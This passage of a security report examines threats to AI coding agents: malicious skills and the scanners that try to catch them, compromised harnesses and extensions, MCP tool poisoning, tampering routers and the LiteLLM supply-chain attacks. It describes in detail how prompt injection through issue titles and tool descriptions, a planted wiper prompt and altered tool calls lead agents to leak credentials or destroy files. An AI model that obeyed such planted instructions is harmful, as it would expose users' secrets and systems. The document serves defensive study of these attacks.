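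Other scanners have a language model read a skill's instructions and scripts together and judge whether the skill's actions fit its stated purpose. For example, a network connection is normal in a skill that deploys websites but odd in one that formats documents. Attackers can try to mislead the model with an innocent-sounding description or instructions addressed to it.

*MALSKILLS* combines the two methods. Rules and a model first list the sensitive operations in every file, such as reading a password or contacting a server. The software then traces how data moves between these operations, and a model assesses the result. One skill in the paper is presented as a troubleshooting aid. It contains instructions for the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle, a settings file that adds the user's Amazon cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script that uploads it. MALSKILLS traces the path from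 the credentials to an outside server.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills from ClawHub, then removed parts of it to see what each contributed.

| Version | Malicious skills flagged, of 100 | Harmless skills flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92 | 5 |
| Without the rules that find sensitive operations | 27 | 0 |
| Without the model's final judgement | 82 | 49 |

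The rules found most of the malicious skills, and the model's judgement prevented most of the false alarms. The table shows the full system's results with GPT-5.3-Codex. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the system caught 95 malicious skills but flagged 24 harmless ones, while with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it caught only 70 and flagged 14 harmless ones.

Reading every skill in full with a strong model is expensive, so Etteib and colleagues use a very small model to choose which passages a larger one reads. They reason that a malicious instruction can work only if the agent's model attends to it. The small model processes the whole skill, and the software measures how much attention each passage receives. The larger model then reads only the five passages that receive the most. Scanning nearly 135,000 skills this way cost about $34, compared with an estimated $76 for reading them in full.

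The shorter reading also caught more of the 131 confirmed malicious skills, finding 109, compared with 81 when the same larger model read everything. Long stretches of harmless documentation apparently made the malicious passage easier to miss. The method did worse with one-line installation commands, which the software often failed to separate from the surrounding text.

A company may not want to send its private skills to an outside model. Ou and colleagues designed their scanner for small models that can run on the company's own machines. It takes 27.4 seconds per skill on one benchmark, which is fast enough for checking a single download, but scanning a registry of 100,000 skills at that rate would take about a month on one machine.

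#### Checking the surrounding repository

A skill that looks suspicious on its own may make sense as part of a larger project. Holzbauer and colleagues took skills that both Cisco's scanner and a reviewer based on GPT-5.3 had flagged, and compared 2,887 of them with the GitHub repositories they came from. A language model judged whether each skill matched the project's documentation and code. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That percentage is a share of flagged skills, not of all skills, and it excludes skills from ClawHub, where no source repository was available.

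The result is good evidence that most of the flags were false alarms, but 0.52% is probably too low an estimate of the share that were correct. A skill stayed on the list only if the repository itself looked suspicious, and to save money the model read at most three code files and 100 lines of each. An attacker who clones a genuine project also copies the documentation that makes a skill look normal. Two researchers checked 18 of the repositories by hand and judged them all benign, but even if 15% of the repositories were malicious, a sample of that size would contain none of them about one time in twenty.

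The check costs about a cent per skill or less, so a marketplace could afford to run it on everything its first scanner flags.

#### Running the skill

Sandboxed execution tests what a skill does instead of how it looks. Liu and colleagues ran each of their 4,287 suspicious skills several times with fake credentials and different inputs, under a 60-second limit. If a fake key left the sandbox, the skill had almost certainly stolen it.

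A malicious skill can still pass if it waits longer than a minute, reacts only to a particular request or detects the sandbox. Wang and colleagues ran the published version of Liu's pipeline on the 57 of Liu's 157 malicious skills that they could still retrieve, and it detected only six. On their own benchmark, it detected 9 of 100. These results may understate how well the pipeline works, because Wang and colleagues were promoting a competing tool and attackers' servers may have closed since the original test. Even so, they suggest that the true rate of malicious skills could be well above Liu's figure of 0.16%.

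Researchers have also shown that disguised skills can pass install-time scanners.

### How well the scanners perform

Scanners often disagree about the same skill. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five.

To find out which scanners are right, a tester needs skills whose status is already known. Guo and colleagues used 3,944 malicious skills, most of which a language model had written for the purpose, and 4,000 of the most-downloaded skills on ClawHub as harmless ones. They tested 12 scanners, counting two products twice because they ran each with and without a language model. They ranked them by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of malicious skills that a scanner flags:

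F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Scanner | All malicious skills flagged | Prompt injections flagged | Harmless skills flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 97.6% | 23.4% | 88.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 86.6% | 74.8% | 15.5% | 85.6% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 83.1% | 36.6% | 80.7% |
| Cisco, rules only | 35.6% | 18.7% | 9.6% | 49.0% |
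| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | Not reported | 2.1% | 43.8% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | Not reported | 0.1% | 35.5% |

Most of the scanners were weakest at detecting prompt injection. Tencent's scanner caught 99.2% of attacks in code but only 74.8% of those in prose. It did worst with skills that make the agent slip biased or false content into its answers, catching 35.8%. These skills are hard to identify from their wording alone because honest skills also tell the agent what role to play and what to write. Sentry's scanner still caught 97.6% of such attacks, so the results don't support the claim in Guo and colleagues' summary that even the strongest scanner collapses on them. The main problem with Sentry's scanner is that it also flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless skills.

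A scanner that flags too much can have a misleadingly high F1 score. Guo's team also tried Attention Tracker, a tool for detecting prompt injection in ordinary prompts, and it flagged every skill, malicious or not. Its F1 was still 66.4%, well above VirusTotal's, because about half of the skills in the test were malicious.

The ranking also depends heavily on which malicious skills the test contains. VirusTotal's recall rose from 21.6% to 87.9% when Guo and colleagues counted only the 703 skills that real attackers had published. Most of those delivered malware through a fake prerequisite, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of them. It caught only 3 of the 33 that mainly stole credentials, and about 7% of the malicious skills that did not come from real attackers. The results for real attacks alone would therefore mislead a buyer, because VirusTotal is mainly good at recognising one common attack.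 The real attackers' skills had also been reported publicly, which gives antivirus companies time to add them to their lists.

Scanner makers' own tests warrant particular caution. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reported that Snyk's critical-level detectors each caught 90% to 100% of its confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 popular ones. Snyk had found those malicious skills by reviewing what its scanner flagged, so a high detection rate was almost guaranteed. In Guo's test, Snyk's scanner caught 77.2% of the real malicious skills and 28.7% of the full set.

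The comparison by Etteib and colleagues has a similar flaw. Their method caught 62 of 65 malicious skills, while Cisco's scanner caught 10. But the sample came from skills that their method or its full-text version had flagged, so it left out any that both had missed. In an earlier laboratory test with 21 attacks that the researchers had planted, their method caught only 11. They also describe Cisco's product as a keyword scanner, which suggests they ran it without its language model. With the model switched on, Cisco's scanner caught about 93% of the malicious skills in both Guo's and Wang's tests.

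Ou and colleagues report that their scanner reached an F1 of 90.5% on Guo's benchmark, slightly above the best score in the table. The two teams share a member. The scanner's F1 was lower, at 80.7%, on the malicious skills that Liu's team had confirmed.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Benchmarks contain roughly equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills, but malicious skills are rare in registries. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious, close to the rate that Liu and colleagues found. A scanner with 90% recall would catch 144 of them. If it also flagged 2% of the 99,840 harmless skills, it would produce 1,997 false alarms. Only about 7% of the roughly 2,140 flagged skills would be malicious. A reviewer spending ten minutes on each would need about nine working weeks, and the scanner would still have missed 16 malicious skills.

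The same scanner would have been far more useful on ClawHub in early 2026. If 11.9% of skills were malicious, as Koi found, about 86% of the scanner's flags would have been correct. At the lower rate, half of its flags would be correct only if it flagged about one in 700 harmless skills.

Applying the benchmark's error rates to the registry with 160 malicious skills gives very different results from the F1 ranking.

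| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 157 | About 23,400 | 0.7% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 139 | About 15,500 | 0.9% |
| VirusTotal, using its recall on real attacks | 141 | About 100 | 58% |

VirusTotal's figure likely overstates its performance. Guo's harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal, so it had little left to flag. Holzbauer and colleagues collected VirusTotal's verdicts for 12,213 skills on ClawHub and found that it had failed 36.2% of them.

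The other two figures may be too pessimistic, because popular skills tend to do more than the average listing, which gives a scanner more to flag. *MALSKILLS* flagged 5% of the harmless skills in its benchmark, which were also popular. At that rate, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms when Wang and colleagues ran it on 150,108 skills. But it flagged only 620 skills in all, 400 of which (65%) were malicious.

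Requiring two scanners to agree would help if they made unrelated mistakes. In that case, if a second scanner with the same error rates were added to the example with 160 malicious skills, both would flag 130 malicious skills and 40 harmless ones, so about 76% of the skills flagged by both would be malicious. In practice, scanners tend to flag the same legitimate behaviour. Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 reviewer had both flagged every skill in Holzbauer's sample, and nearly all of those skills looked harmless when read alongside their repositories.

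Liu and colleagues got better results by following a lightweight check with a different, more intensive one. Their rules and language model narrowed 98,380 skills to 4,287, of which 3.7% were malicious. The sandbox narrowed the 4,287 to 762, of which 20.6% were malicious. Two researchers still had to read all 762 to find the 157 malicious skills.

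## The harness as a dependency

A developer who never installs a skill still depends on the harness, because everything the model reads or does passes through it.

### What a harness controls

| What the harness controls | Example | What an attacker who controls it could do |
|---|---|---|
| What enters the prompt | Codex adds standing instructions to the developer's sentence | Give the model orders that the developer never sees |
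| Which tools exist | A plug-in adds new commands and MCP servers | Add a tool that leaks data |
| Which actions need approval | The harness asks before deleting files | Turn the question off |
| What it remembers | Codex shortens long conversations | Drop a warning, or keep a planted instruction |
| Where data goes | The settings contain the address of the model provider | Read every prompt and answer |

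Approval rules are easy to get wrong. Amazon Web Services acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that its coding assistant could run commands such as "find", "grep" and "echo" without asking the user. These look harmless, but "find" can also run another program on every file it finds. Instructions in a malicious file could therefore lead the assistant to run an attacker's code, and invisible characters could hide those instructions from the user.

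According to the release notes for OpenClaw *v2026.8.1*, an approval now applies only to the exact command, session and person it was given for. The harness can also pass a protected credential to a supported service without showing it to the model, so the model can't leak it.

Plug-ins give these powers to outside developers. According to JFrog's *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings*, one plug-in can combine skills, MCP servers and hooks, and the hooks run commands directly on the developer's machine. JFrog has a commercial interest here because it sells a repository for managing plug-ins, but Red Hat gives a similar account of Claude Code, whose plug-ins run outside any sandbox.

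### One model in two harnesses

Even an honest harness can greatly change how well a model performs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which are shown below.

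| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The usual comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best score from each harness. The gap is about 36 points when both harnesses run at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort, so adding a fixed number of points can't correct for the harness. Raising the effort from low to maximum improved Astra's score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by less than one in the Provider Adapter, where it had almost no room to improve.

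Besides scoring higher, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times faster on the games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort. OpenAI had seen a similar effect with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) were retained reasoning and condensed history, the same two that distinguish the Provider Adapter.

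Comparisons between models are misleading if the harness changes too. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, The Next Web included, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness. This is still eight times Sol's score, so the headline's claim that the number came from the harness is only partly right.

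Harness makers have an incentive to publish such comparisons. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness and contrasts this with the model's official 30.16%. The vendor measured the higher figure itself, and the two are comparable only if they cover the same games.

Scores and safety test results depend on both the model and the harness that ran it. If a developer tests a model in a harness that requires confirmation before deleting files, the result reveals little about how the same model behaves in a harness that doesn't. A new release of the harness can also make results worse while the weights stay the same, and a buyer might wrongly suspect the provider of substituting a different model.

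### Lookalikes, tampered extensions and project files

Attackers publish lookalike harnesses just as they publish lookalike packages. MyBroadband's *Claude Code trojan found in NPM* (2025) describes a package called "@chatgptclaude_club/claude-code", which contained the real Claude Code and three extra files. Those files intercepted traffic to Anthropic, captured users' prompts, conversations and login details, and let the attacker run commands through their Claude accounts. The copy worked like the original, so users had little reason to suspect it. The package had 435 downloads when npm removed it.

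Search rankings can lead developers to install fake extensions. In 2025, a developer using the Cursor editor installed a fake extension for Solidity, a language for writing cryptocurrency contracts, and lost $500,000. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* reports that the fake ranked fourth in the search results and the real one eighth. The fake had fewer downloads but a more recent update, which probably raised its ranking.

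Checking the publisher's name doesn't help if the attacker can publish under the real one. On 29 October 2026, someone with access to Cursor's extension marketplace posted altered versions of the Claude Code extension. *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026) says they appeared under Anthropic's verified account. Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026) says they were available for about 11 hours. Early reports blamed Open VSX, a marketplace that several editors use. Phorion, the security company that found the malware, corrected this to Cursor's own marketplace, according to menow.fr's *Claude Code : deux versions piégées sur Cursor*.

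The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) explains that the code added the attacker's login key to the machine and opened a tunnel for the attacker to connect through. The code also reported the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials, which the attacker could use to decide which machines to access first.

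Cursor says the remote access failed on most machines because one step needed administrator rights. The malware still installed the attacker's key and start-up scripts, and removing the extension leaves them in place. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Microsoft found no malicious copies on its own marketplace or npm, and that Anthropic told Microsoft its systems were intact.

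An attacker can also exploit a harness through the files it reads, without changing the harness itself. Many harnesses read settings from the project folder, which may have come from a stranger. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) disclosed that Amazon Q Developer could automatically run commands from a project's configuration files. The user first had to mark the project as trusted, but this is a weak safeguard because a job applicant who downloads a coding test will normally trust it in order to do the test. According to SC Media, possible lures include fake coding tests, and an attacker could steal cloud credentials, among other things. AWS released a fix on 12 May 2026, about three weeks after the security company Wiz reported the flaw.

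Malware that arrives another way can use the same files to stay on a machine. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Shai-Hulud, a family of worms that adds start-up hooks to Claude Code's settings, as the "project-init" skill did.

### Amazon Q, July 2025

The attack on Amazon Q Developer's extension for Visual Studio Code, a code editor, began in Amazon's release system. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says the system held a GitHub access token with more permissions than it needed. An attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's automated process included it in the next release.

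Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses public records to trace the attack. On 13 July, the attacker saved a malicious prompt in a file that looked like a backup. Twenty minutes later, the attacker changed the packaging script to copy this file into the extension only when building a version for customers, so tests would have run on a clean copy.

The prompt instructed the assistant to return the machine to a near-factory state and delete the user's files and cloud resources. The extension was supposed to start Amazon Q with this prompt and two options, one that trusted all tools and one that stopped the assistant from asking the user anything. The attack needed no separate malicious program because the assistant could already delete files and the two options removed the approval step.

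Amazon released the altered version, 1.84.0, on 17 July and replaced it with 1.85.0 about 31 hours later. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) gives 964,000 installs, but that is the extension's total since launch. Fewer people must have received 1.84.0, since not everyone updates within 31 hours.

The attack caused no known damage. AWS says that a syntax error stopped the code from running and that no customer resources were affected. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that the prompt was deliberately defective, as a warning about Amazon's security. Nobody can check that claim from the code alone, because a deliberate mistake looks the same as an accidental one.

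The attacker also claimed that Amazon had handed over administrator credentials after a pull request (a proposed code change) in late June. Zenity Labs searched GitHub's public archive and found no activity by the attacker's account in the repository that month. The attacker may have used another account, but the over-broad token is the better-supported explanation.

Amazon first told customers about the problem on 23 July, four days after the fix. In that public notice, Amazon said that someone had "attempted" a code change, which made it sound as if the attack had failed before release. Two days later, Amazon updated the notice to confirm that the malicious code had shipped with the extension.

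### Cline, February 2026

The Cline incident started with an AI agent that Cline used to sort bug reports. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company set up an automated job in December 2025 in which Claude read every new report on GitHub. Any GitHub user could submit text to the agent, and the agent could run shell commands, so an attacker could put instructions in the title of a report and have Claude carry them out.

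That job had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a cache of reusable files with the job that published nightly releases. An attacker could fill the cache beyond its 10-gigabyte limit so that GitHub deleted the genuine files, then add malicious ones under the names the release job expected. The release job would load them and run the attacker's code with access to Cline's publishing tokens.

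The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and started replacing its tokens. Staff deleted the wrong npm token. The management page they checked showed no active tokens, but it didn't list the exposed one.

On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only changes were a new version number and one line that installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. The main program file was identical to the previous release, so checking only that file's hash would have found nothing wrong. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) records that Cline withdrew its recommendation of the release about eight hours later.

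Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites an estimate by the security company StepSecurity of roughly 4,000 downloads, which can include automated ones. Cline says that nobody lost data, which fits the evidence, and the official advisory rates the severity as low. Cline also says that OpenClaw poses no security risk, but this is too generous because OpenClaw is an agent that can run commands, and these users hadn't chosen to install it or reviewed its settings.

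The damage could have been much worse. Khan argues in *Clinejection* that the same weakness exposed the tokens for Cline's editor extensions, which had millions of users. Cline had successfully replaced those tokens. It also compared every release since December with its source code and found no other unauthorised version.

### Plugin4Shell and the missing check

Pinning a plug-in to a version protects a developer only if the agent installs that version. In September 2026, the security company AIR reported in *Plugin4Shell* that four popular coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) did not check that the installed version matched the pinned one.

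Git, the system that stores most plug-ins' code, identifies each saved version by a hash of 40 characters. It also lets authors give names to branches, which are separate lines of development. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* explains how an attacker who controlled a plug-in's repository could exploit this:

1. The attacker submits a harmless version, and the marketplace reviews it and pins its hash.
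2. The attacker creates a branch whose name is that same hash, puts malicious code in it and makes it the default.
3. The agent asks Git for the hash, and Git returns the branch.
4. The agent reports that it has installed the pinned version.

Gemini CLI fetched the code differently but was vulnerable to a similar trick. In every case, the agent could have detected the swap by comparing the hash of the version it received with the hash it had requested.

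Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins in the background by default, so when the marketplace moved the pin to a new version, the swap could reach existing users without any action on their part.

AIR built working attacks against four major AI coding agents in May and told the vendors in June, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026).

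| Agent | Vendor's response by AIR's disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google retired the product and directed users to Antigravity |

GitHub replied that its platform rejects branch names that look like hashes. That blocks the attack on three of the agents when the plug-in is stored on GitHub, but not the variant that affects Gemini CLI. AIR answered that Copilot also accepts plug-ins from other sites, some of which, including Bitbucket, allow such names.

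AIR calls this the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem and says it left millions of agents vulnerable. The claim to be first is hard to accept after the Cline incident seven months earlier. AIR reaches millions by counting the users of the four products, but the branch trick works only against people whose plug-ins come from a host that allows it. AIR also sells a plug-in marketplace that it says was unaffected. Still, the technical finding is specific enough for others to check, and two vendors changed their software in response.

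### MCP servers

An MCP server gives the harness a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The harness puts these descriptions in the prompt to indicate when the model should use each tool. Whoever runs the server can therefore add text to the prompt even if the model never calls the tool.

Suppose a server offers a tool for converting currencies. Its description includes an instruction for the model to first read the user's configuration file and copy the contents into a field called "context", supposedly to keep the rates accurate. The user sees a request to convert 100 euros. If the model complies and the harness lets it read the file, the server receives the configuration file along with the amount, in an attack that researchers call tool poisoning.

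*MCPTox*, a benchmark from August 2025, tested how often 20 models follow such descriptions, using 1,312 malicious cases built on 45 real MCP servers. The attack worked on OpenAI's o1-mini 72.8% of the time. More capable models were often easier to exploit, apparently because they follow instructions better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in fewer than 3% of cases. Some of the remaining attacks may still have failed, because a model can misunderstand the instruction without refusing it. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may resist better. The results also apply to the models more than to complete agents, because a harness that requires approval before opening a file can block an action the model has attempted.

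A server can also become malicious after people have come to trust it. The postmark-mcp package on npm let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service that was not involved in the package. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that the package had worked normally for 15 versions. The next version added a line of code that secretly copied every message to an address controlled by the developer. Those messages could have included password resets, invoices and internal letters.

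Asking the user to approve each email would not have helped. The agent requested a message to the right person with the right text, and the harness showed that request. The server then added the hidden recipient in code that was not visible to the harness. Blocking connections to unknown network addresses would also have failed, because Postmark's real service delivered both copies.

Koi estimated that the package leaked between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day, assuming that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads represented active organisations, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. The real number could be far lower.

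Users who had pinned the package to an earlier version would not have received the extra line, but many projects accept a range of versions. Molecule AI rates this practice as a high risk in an audit of its own plug-ins. Even pinning an exact version controls only the code that runs on the user's machine. If the MCP server runs on someone else's computer, its operator can change what a tool does at any time without changing the name and description that the user approved.

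## Routers between the harness and the model

A router forwards an agent's requests to model providers and returns every answer to the agent. It receives the whole conversation, including the source code, the output of earlier commands and any password that appears in them, whereas an MCP server receives only the requests for its own tools.

### Why encryption doesn't keep a router out

A router for language models can read everything that passes through it, unlike a home internet router, which passes along encrypted data it can't read. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* explains that this is possible because the router ends the harness's TLS session (TLS is the standard encryption for web traffic) and opens another to the provider.

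TLS works as designed when the harness connects to a router. It confirms that the harness reached the address the developer entered in the settings and stops anyone on the network from listening in, but it doesn't limit what the router does with the request.

Routers can also forward requests to other routers. The main study of the risks is *Your Agent Is Mine* by Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied malicious skills. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) summarises the full text, including its example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller gets its access from a larger aggregator, which goes through OpenRouter to the company that hosts the model. Each can read and change the traffic, but the developer chose only the reseller and can't see the others.

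### How a changed tool call passes as genuine

Suppose the model calls the shell tool with the command "echo hello", which prints "hello", and the router changes the command to "echo goodbye". The harness checks that the reply is in the right format, that a shell tool exists and that the command is text. Both versions pass, so the harness prints "goodbye". No provider signs its tool calls, so nothing ties the command to the model's original answer.

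The model may not detect the change either, because the harness sends the conversation back through the same router, which can restore the original command before the provider receives it.

A developer who approves each command would see "echo goodbye", but would have no reason to object unless they knew what the model had written. Attackers can also make the change hard to spot, for example by replacing a package name with a lookalike. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) tests four levels of subtlety, from replacing the whole response to adding text that a language model has polished.

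Liu and colleagues built a router that made such changes and connected it to four harnesses: OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code. None of the harnesses checked whether a response had been altered. According to Crosley, replaced commands always arrived in a valid form, and replaced package names did so 99.6% of the time. These figures don't measure how many commands would have run, since a permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped them.

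### What 428 routers did

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. In a sandbox, they sent a coding agent's requests through each router and ran every tool call that came back. They also exposed to the routers the key to a cryptocurrency wallet and canary credentials, which are fake cloud logins that alert their owner when somebody uses them.

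| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted Amazon cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The researchers counted an insertion only if an attacker controlled the new command or package. The count of 17 is a minimum for credential theft, because a router that copies a credential without using it leaves no trace. The wallet held less than $50, so a thief who wanted larger sums might have left it alone.

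One of the 28 paid routers (3.6%) tampered with tool calls, compared with 2% of the free routers, but the paid sample is too small for a useful comparison because one case more or fewer would change the result. None of the paid routers misused credentials, which is only weak evidence that they are safer. If they misused credentials as often as the free ones, a sample of 28 would still contain no cases about 30% of the time.

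The sample comes mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free routers in it used one of two open-source templates. The sample excludes corporate and invitation-only services, so the rates are weak evidence about a company's own gateway or a large commercial service such as OpenRouter.

The test results also can't always show which router is responsible. If a router gets its answers from another router, either one could have changed the tool call or stolen the credential. The developer is at risk in both cases, but a public blacklist based on these tests could include an honest seller.

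### Why clean tests can't clear a router

A buyer might test a router before relying on it. If a router altered 3% of tool calls at random, 100 test calls would expose it about 95% of the time.

The calculation fails if the router attacks only under particular conditions. One router in the study behaved normally for the first 50 requests, so a buyer who stopped testing at 40 would have found nothing. Another attacked only when the agent was running commands without approval on a project written in the programming languages Rust or Go, so no number of tests on a Python project would have exposed it.

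A tester who knew these two conditions could reproduce them. But Crosley lists other possible triggers, including the tool, words in the prompt, the user and the time, and nobody can try every combination. The study's count of nine malicious routers is therefore a minimum, since others may have had triggers that the researchers' tests did not set off.

### What the decoys received

An honest router operator can still expose customers if the service it buys from is stolen or poorly protected. In one of two tests of this risk, Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups that router operators use. Other people generated 100 million GPT-5.4 tokens with it, and the traffic included more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers couldn't always tell from the logs whether a router operator, an unrelated person or a longer chain of routers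 had used the key.

The researchers then set up decoy routers with known flaws or weak passwords at 20 domains and 20 IP addresses. Strangers found them and began sending other people's requests through them. The decoys handled 2 billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. Crosley reports that the researchers kept only summary data and hashes from this traffic.

In 401 of the 440 sessions (91%), Codex ran commands without asking for approval, a setting often called YOLO mode. An attacker in the researchers' position could have changed a command and had it run before anybody read it. However, the sample includes only sessions that passed through these relays, and Codex users in general may be more careful.

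### Three defences on the user's machine

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a user can install without the provider's help. Crosley reports the results, which all come from artificial examples the researchers generated.

| Defence | Replaced commands caught | Replaced packages caught | Attacks with a trigger caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% | 100% | Not measured | 1.0% |
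| Anomaly screening | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |
| Transparency log | None | None | None | None |

The policy gate blocks downloads from sites that are not on an approved list and installations of packages that are not on it. Its false alarms were all downloads from legitimate mirror sites missing from the list. The gate caught every test attack, but those attacks used sites and packages that it was built to reject. When the researchers simulated an attacker who knew about the gate and used an approved site or a script already on the machine, every attack got through. A gate that lists only websites would also miss a lookalike package from a trusted registry.

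Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features, such as a risky shell command. If one tool call in 1,000 were malicious, only about 1.3% of the screening's warnings about replaced commands would be correct. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, the screening caught 43.5% of the replaced commands and almost none of the replaced packages.

The log stores a record of each request and response, so that a company can later work out which sessions went through a bad router. It does not block any traffic. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes.

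The router has already read any secrets in the outgoing request, so none of these defences can hide them from the router. A provider's signature on each response would reveal a changed tool call but wouldn't hide the secrets. Running the router in attested hardware could both reveal changes and protect secrets, but its operator would have to adopt that hardware.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

A company can avoid unknown operators by running its own gateway. LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, connects to many providers through a single interface. The company then has to trust the software and anyone who can publish a new version of it.

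On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. Datadog Security Labs confirms that these were releases of the real package, not a lookalike. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that the company thinks the attack came through Trivy, a security scanner that its automated build process used without pinning its version. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and the altered scanner ran in the same environment as LiteLLM's publishing passwords. By this account, the attackers took the passwords and uploaded their own versions directly to PyPI.

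Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues instead call the attack dependency confusion. The company's account is more convincing because it explains how the attackers could publish under LiteLLM's real name.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the malware searched for cloud credentials, login keys, database passwords and environment variables. It encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that LiteLLM doesn't own. The notice doesn't mention changes to tool calls, though an attacker who controlled the gateway's code could have made them. In version 1.82.8, an added start-up file ran the malware whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. SOCRadar (2026) adds that many victims may not have chosen LiteLLM themselves, because agent frameworks such as CrewAI could install it as an unpinned dependency.

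A mistake by the attackers helped expose the malware. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch found it after the package crashed inside Cursor. The project's GitHub page had no release matching the package. Without the crash, the malware might have gone undetected for longer.

Accounts differ on how long the attackers had. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI is the better source because it carried out the quarantine and published a timeline, in which the first user report came 79 minutes after upload. LiteLLM's notice tells users to check anything they installed up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload, so users who followed it would still have checked the whole period.

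PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, including automated downloads. It estimated from the download rate that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. LiteLLM says its official container image, a ready-to-run package of the gateway, was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked a stolen 153-gigabyte archive to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Some of those domains may belong to services that the victims used, so fewer than 2,488 companies may have lost data.

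### The second compromise, October 2026

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes signed container images and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that the company's own pipeline still "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's investigation:

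1. In May, LiteLLM exposed the master key to an experimental system in a public repository. Staff noticed but never cancelled the key.
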